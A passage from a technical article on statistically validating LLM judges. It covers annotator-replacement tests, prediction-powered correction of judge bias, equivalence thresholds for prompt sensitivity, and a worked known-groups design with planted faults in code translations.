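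Adding items helps a bad judge in the label-free check but not here. If the judge's shortfall is larger than ε, the null hypothesis is true, and a larger sample only makes that clearer. For three of their ten datasets, Calderon and colleagues found that even the best LLM failed at an ε of 0.1, however many items they used.

Newer models have since overtaken the six LLMs tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one LLM passed with at least one prompting method. Results often varied within a single task. For example, when the LLMs described photographs of skin lesions, all passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

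Easy items can have much the same effect as a wide gap between two models, even though that gap does not enter the calculation. If the judge is closer on 20 of 100 hard items and the person is closer on 50, the shortfall is 0.30, and the judge fails even with the allowance for experts. Adding 200 items so easy that everyone gives the same mark reduces the shortfall to 0.10, and the same judge passes with p below 0.001. The sample therefore has to resemble the answers the judge will mark in use.

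### Replacing one mark in a panel

The original test needs the same people to mark every item, which rules out many crowdsourced datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), by several members of the same team, removes this requirement. It draws three human marks per item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement among the three before and after the replacement. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees. Repeating this on many resampled sets of items shows how uncertain the change in agreement is. The judge passes if the data rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%.

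In simulations with known true labels, a judge more accurate than the people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time at every sample size. A check on a judge should work this way, but the significance test on judge scores does the opposite, since a larger benchmark helps a poor judge pass. However, the simulated error rates differed in steps of ten percentage points. A judge only slightly worse than the people would fall within the allowance, and more items would make it more likely to pass.

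The evidence from real data is encouraging but comes from only one dataset, CIFAR-10H, which contains human labels for images whose true categories are known. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Across 20 datasets, LLMs passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best prompt for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Luna on 9 of 17. Even a strong model can fail on some tasks, so passing one task is weak evidence that a judge will work on another.

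Low human agreement makes the result less reliable, because the allowance grows with disagreement. Three marks form three pairs, and if one mark is random, only one pair still agrees better than chance, so α falls to about a third. When human agreement is 0.6, a random judge fails because α drops by 0.4 and the allowance is only 0.04. When human agreement is 0.05, α drops by only about 0.03 and the allowance is 0.095, so a random judge can pass. Omar and colleagues found that random judges start to pass when human agreement is below 0.1, and they advise against using the test below 0.2.

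Both annotator tests pool all the items. A judge that is slightly generous to one model and slightly harsh to another can agree with people as well as people agree with each other and still reverse a close comparison. Anyone comparing two models should also look at the judge's errors on each model separately.

### Correcting the comparison instead of approving the judge

High agreement with people is a poor safeguard against that problem. In simulations of scores from 1 to 5, Arawjo gave judges various biases and ran significance tests on models that were equal. For several common agreement measures, false positives were most frequent when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that many researchers call almost perfect. The false positive rate returned to the nominal 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. Based on the formula for the expected t, the reason may be that agreement rises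 as noise falls, and with less noise in the denominator, even a small differential bias becomes significant.

Arawjo's remedy is prediction-powered inference, a method that accepts that the judge may be biased and corrects the comparison. People mark a random sample of the items, and the tester uses their marks to estimate the judge's error:

corrected gap = judge's gap on all items + (human gap − judge's gap, both on the labelled items)

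Suppose a judge scores two models on 1,000 items and puts one ahead by 0.2 points. On 50 labelled items, people put that model ahead by 0.6 points and the judge by 0.1. The judge understated the gap by 0.5 points on those items, so the corrected estimate is 0.7 points. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the correction, which comes from only 50 items. Keeping the judge's original narrow interval would make the corrected estimate look far more precise than it is.

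Arawjo's software, evalstats, also gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, which it estimates from the labelled items. If the scores are worthless, the weight falls towards 0 and the result depends only on the human marks. The method therefore works even with a bad judge, so a significant corrected result is not evidence that the judge is good. In the interview-app example, the correction did not reduce the judge's preference for long answers.

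The calculation does produce one useful measure of the judge, which is how many human marks its scores are worth. If people label n of N items and the judge's scores have a squared correlation of ρ² with theirs, the corrected comparison is about as precise as one based on

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

human labels. With 30 labels, 300 judged items and a ρ² of 0.4, this comes to 47. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using.

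For a paired comparison of two models, the relevant correlation is between the judge's item-by-item differences and the human ones. If the human marks are accurate, then in the notation of the expected t,

ρ² = σ_Δ² / (σ_Δ² + 2σ_J²)

ρ² doesn't depend on the average gap Δ. In the earlier example, it is 0.33 for the judge with noise of 1 point and 0.02 for the judge with noise of 5 points. With 100 labels and 1,000 items, the good judge's scores are worth 43 additional labels and the poor judge's are worth two. These values are the same at a gap of 3 points, where the poor judge nearly always passes the significance test.

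A judge's value still depends on the models being compared, because ρ² depends on the spread σ_Δ of their true differences. If that spread were 6.8 points, even L10 would have a ρ² of about 0.53, because its errors would be modest compared with the real differences. A ρ² from one pair of models may therefore be quite wrong for another.

The correction's accuracy depends on the labels. The tester has to pick the labelled items at random and have people mark both models' answers to each one. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labelled items and refuses to report results for fewer than 15. Adjusting the judge's prompt on the same items would bias the correction, because the judge would then make fewer errors on them than on the rest.

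With these precautions, the method did well on the real student essays, where the raw scores of six judges had produced a false difference between topics. Arawjo ran the corrected analysis 300 times, each time with a random choice of 30 labelled essays per topic. The main test was significant in 5% of these runs, the rate expected if the topics were equal.

### Testing against a difference that matters

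Researchers can also make a significance test more demanding by changing its null hypothesis. They test whether a difference is larger than the smallest one that would matter, rather than whether it is zero.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did this to study how much a judge's verdicts change when its instructions are reworded. They gave 25 judges 880 items under two wordings and repeated each wording unchanged. They measured the effect of rewording as the judge's agreement between the two wordings minus its agreement with itself on the same wording.

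They explain that testing this effect against zero is almost pointless, because any two prompts whose verdicts differ even slightly have a true effect below zero, and with enough data the test is bound to reject. They therefore treated effects smaller than 0.02, or two percentage points of agreement, as too small to matter, and tested against that value.

| Task | Mean effect of rewording | Different from zero | Clearly larger than 0.02 |
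|---|---|---|---|
| Rating coherence from 1 to 5 | −0.181 | Yes | Yes |
| Checking facts | −0.057 | Yes | Yes |
| Choosing the preferred answer | −0.045 | Yes | Not established |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | −0.034 | Yes | Not established |

Judges from the same company are likely to share weaknesses, and the last column allows for this. When Bellibatlu and colleagues treated all the judges as independent, every task cleared the threshold. They disclose that they set the threshold after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have cleared it. A smallest difference of interest is most convincing when the researcher fixes it before collecting data.

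In the label-free check, such a threshold would catch a judge that the ordinary t-test can't. The noiseless judge that divides every true difference by ten would fail a test against 0.25 when the real gap is 0.5. An upper limit would catch a judge that exaggerates. Neither limit makes sense unless the tester knows how large the gap should be, which is what the COSMIN panel wanted researchers to state in advance for health questionnaires.

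### A worked design for a known-groups check

A tester with a single expert can set up a comparison in which the gap between the models is known. Suppose a team wants a judge to compare successive versions of its code translator, which typically differ by about half a point on the judge's scale. Comparing the translator with a much weaker model would be easy, but it would test the judge on a far larger gap than the ones between versions.

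The team collects 400 good translations and makes a copy of each. It adds a fault to a random half of the copies, and the expert confirms that each fault lowers the score by one point under the marking scheme. The originals are then exactly 0.5 points better than the copies on average, and the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the usual improvement were 0.2 points, the team would add faults to a fifth of the copies instead. The judge scores each original and each copy in a separate request so that it cannot compare them.

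Before running the judge, the team writes down that it expects a difference of 0.5 points and will accept the judge only if the 95% confidence interval lies entirely between 0.25 and 0.75. It will also report the effect size of the item-by-item differences. The table gives typical results for five judges and the probability that each would pass an ordinary one-sided significance test.

| Judge | Mean difference (95% interval) | Effect size (95% interval) | Passes ordinary test |
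|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.50 (0.45 to 0.55) | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) | 1.00 |
| Noise of 1 point | 0.50 (0.35 to 0.65) | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.43) | 1.00 |
| Noise of 5 points | 0.50 (−0.19 to 1.19) | 0.07 (−0.03 to 0.17) | 0.41 |
| No noise, divides differences by ten | 0.05 (0.045 to 0.055) | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) | 1.00 |
| Noise of 5 points, deducts 5 points per fault | 2.50 (1.77 to 3.23) | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.43) | 1.00 |

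Four of the five judges pass the ordinary test every time, and the fifth passes in two runs out of five. Only the perfect judge and the one with a noise of 1 point pass when the acceptance range is used. The noisier of these two has an interval entirely within the range in only about five runs out of six, so accepting it 95% of the time would take about 550 translations.

Both columns of results are necessary. The mean difference shows which two judges get the size of the gap wrong. The effect size misses this error because it doesn't change when a judge stretches or compresses its scores, but it is the better guide to noise. It doesn't grow with the number of items, whereas the mean difference of the judge with a noise of 5 points would start to fit into the acceptance range at around 3,100 translations. The perfect judge's effect size of 1.00 is the reference for the other judges.

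The team can also calculate the smallest gap the judge could reliably detect. Bellibatlu and colleagues report a minimum detectable effect of 2.8 standard errors, which is the true difference that a two-sided test would find 80% of the time. With 400 items, that is 0.21 points for the judge with a noise of 1 point and 0.99 points for the judge with a noise of 5. If a developer's new versions are usually half a point better, the noisier judge would miss most of the improvements.

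The originals and copies are nearly identical in style, so comparing them can't reveal a judge's preference for length or formatting. As a control, the team makes another copy of each translation with longer comments but the same quality, and expects a score difference of zero. A judge that gives longer answers an extra half point will show a difference of about 0.5, and should be rejected if the team's own versions are likely to differ in length.

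Planted faults may be easier to spot than a translator's own, and the judge may have weaknesses that the planted faults don't reveal. The expert's remaining hours are therefore best spent on the first real comparison of two versions. If the expert marks both versions' translations of 30 randomly chosen programs, the team can correct the judge's result and get a first estimate of ρ² on the kind of output the judge is meant to score.
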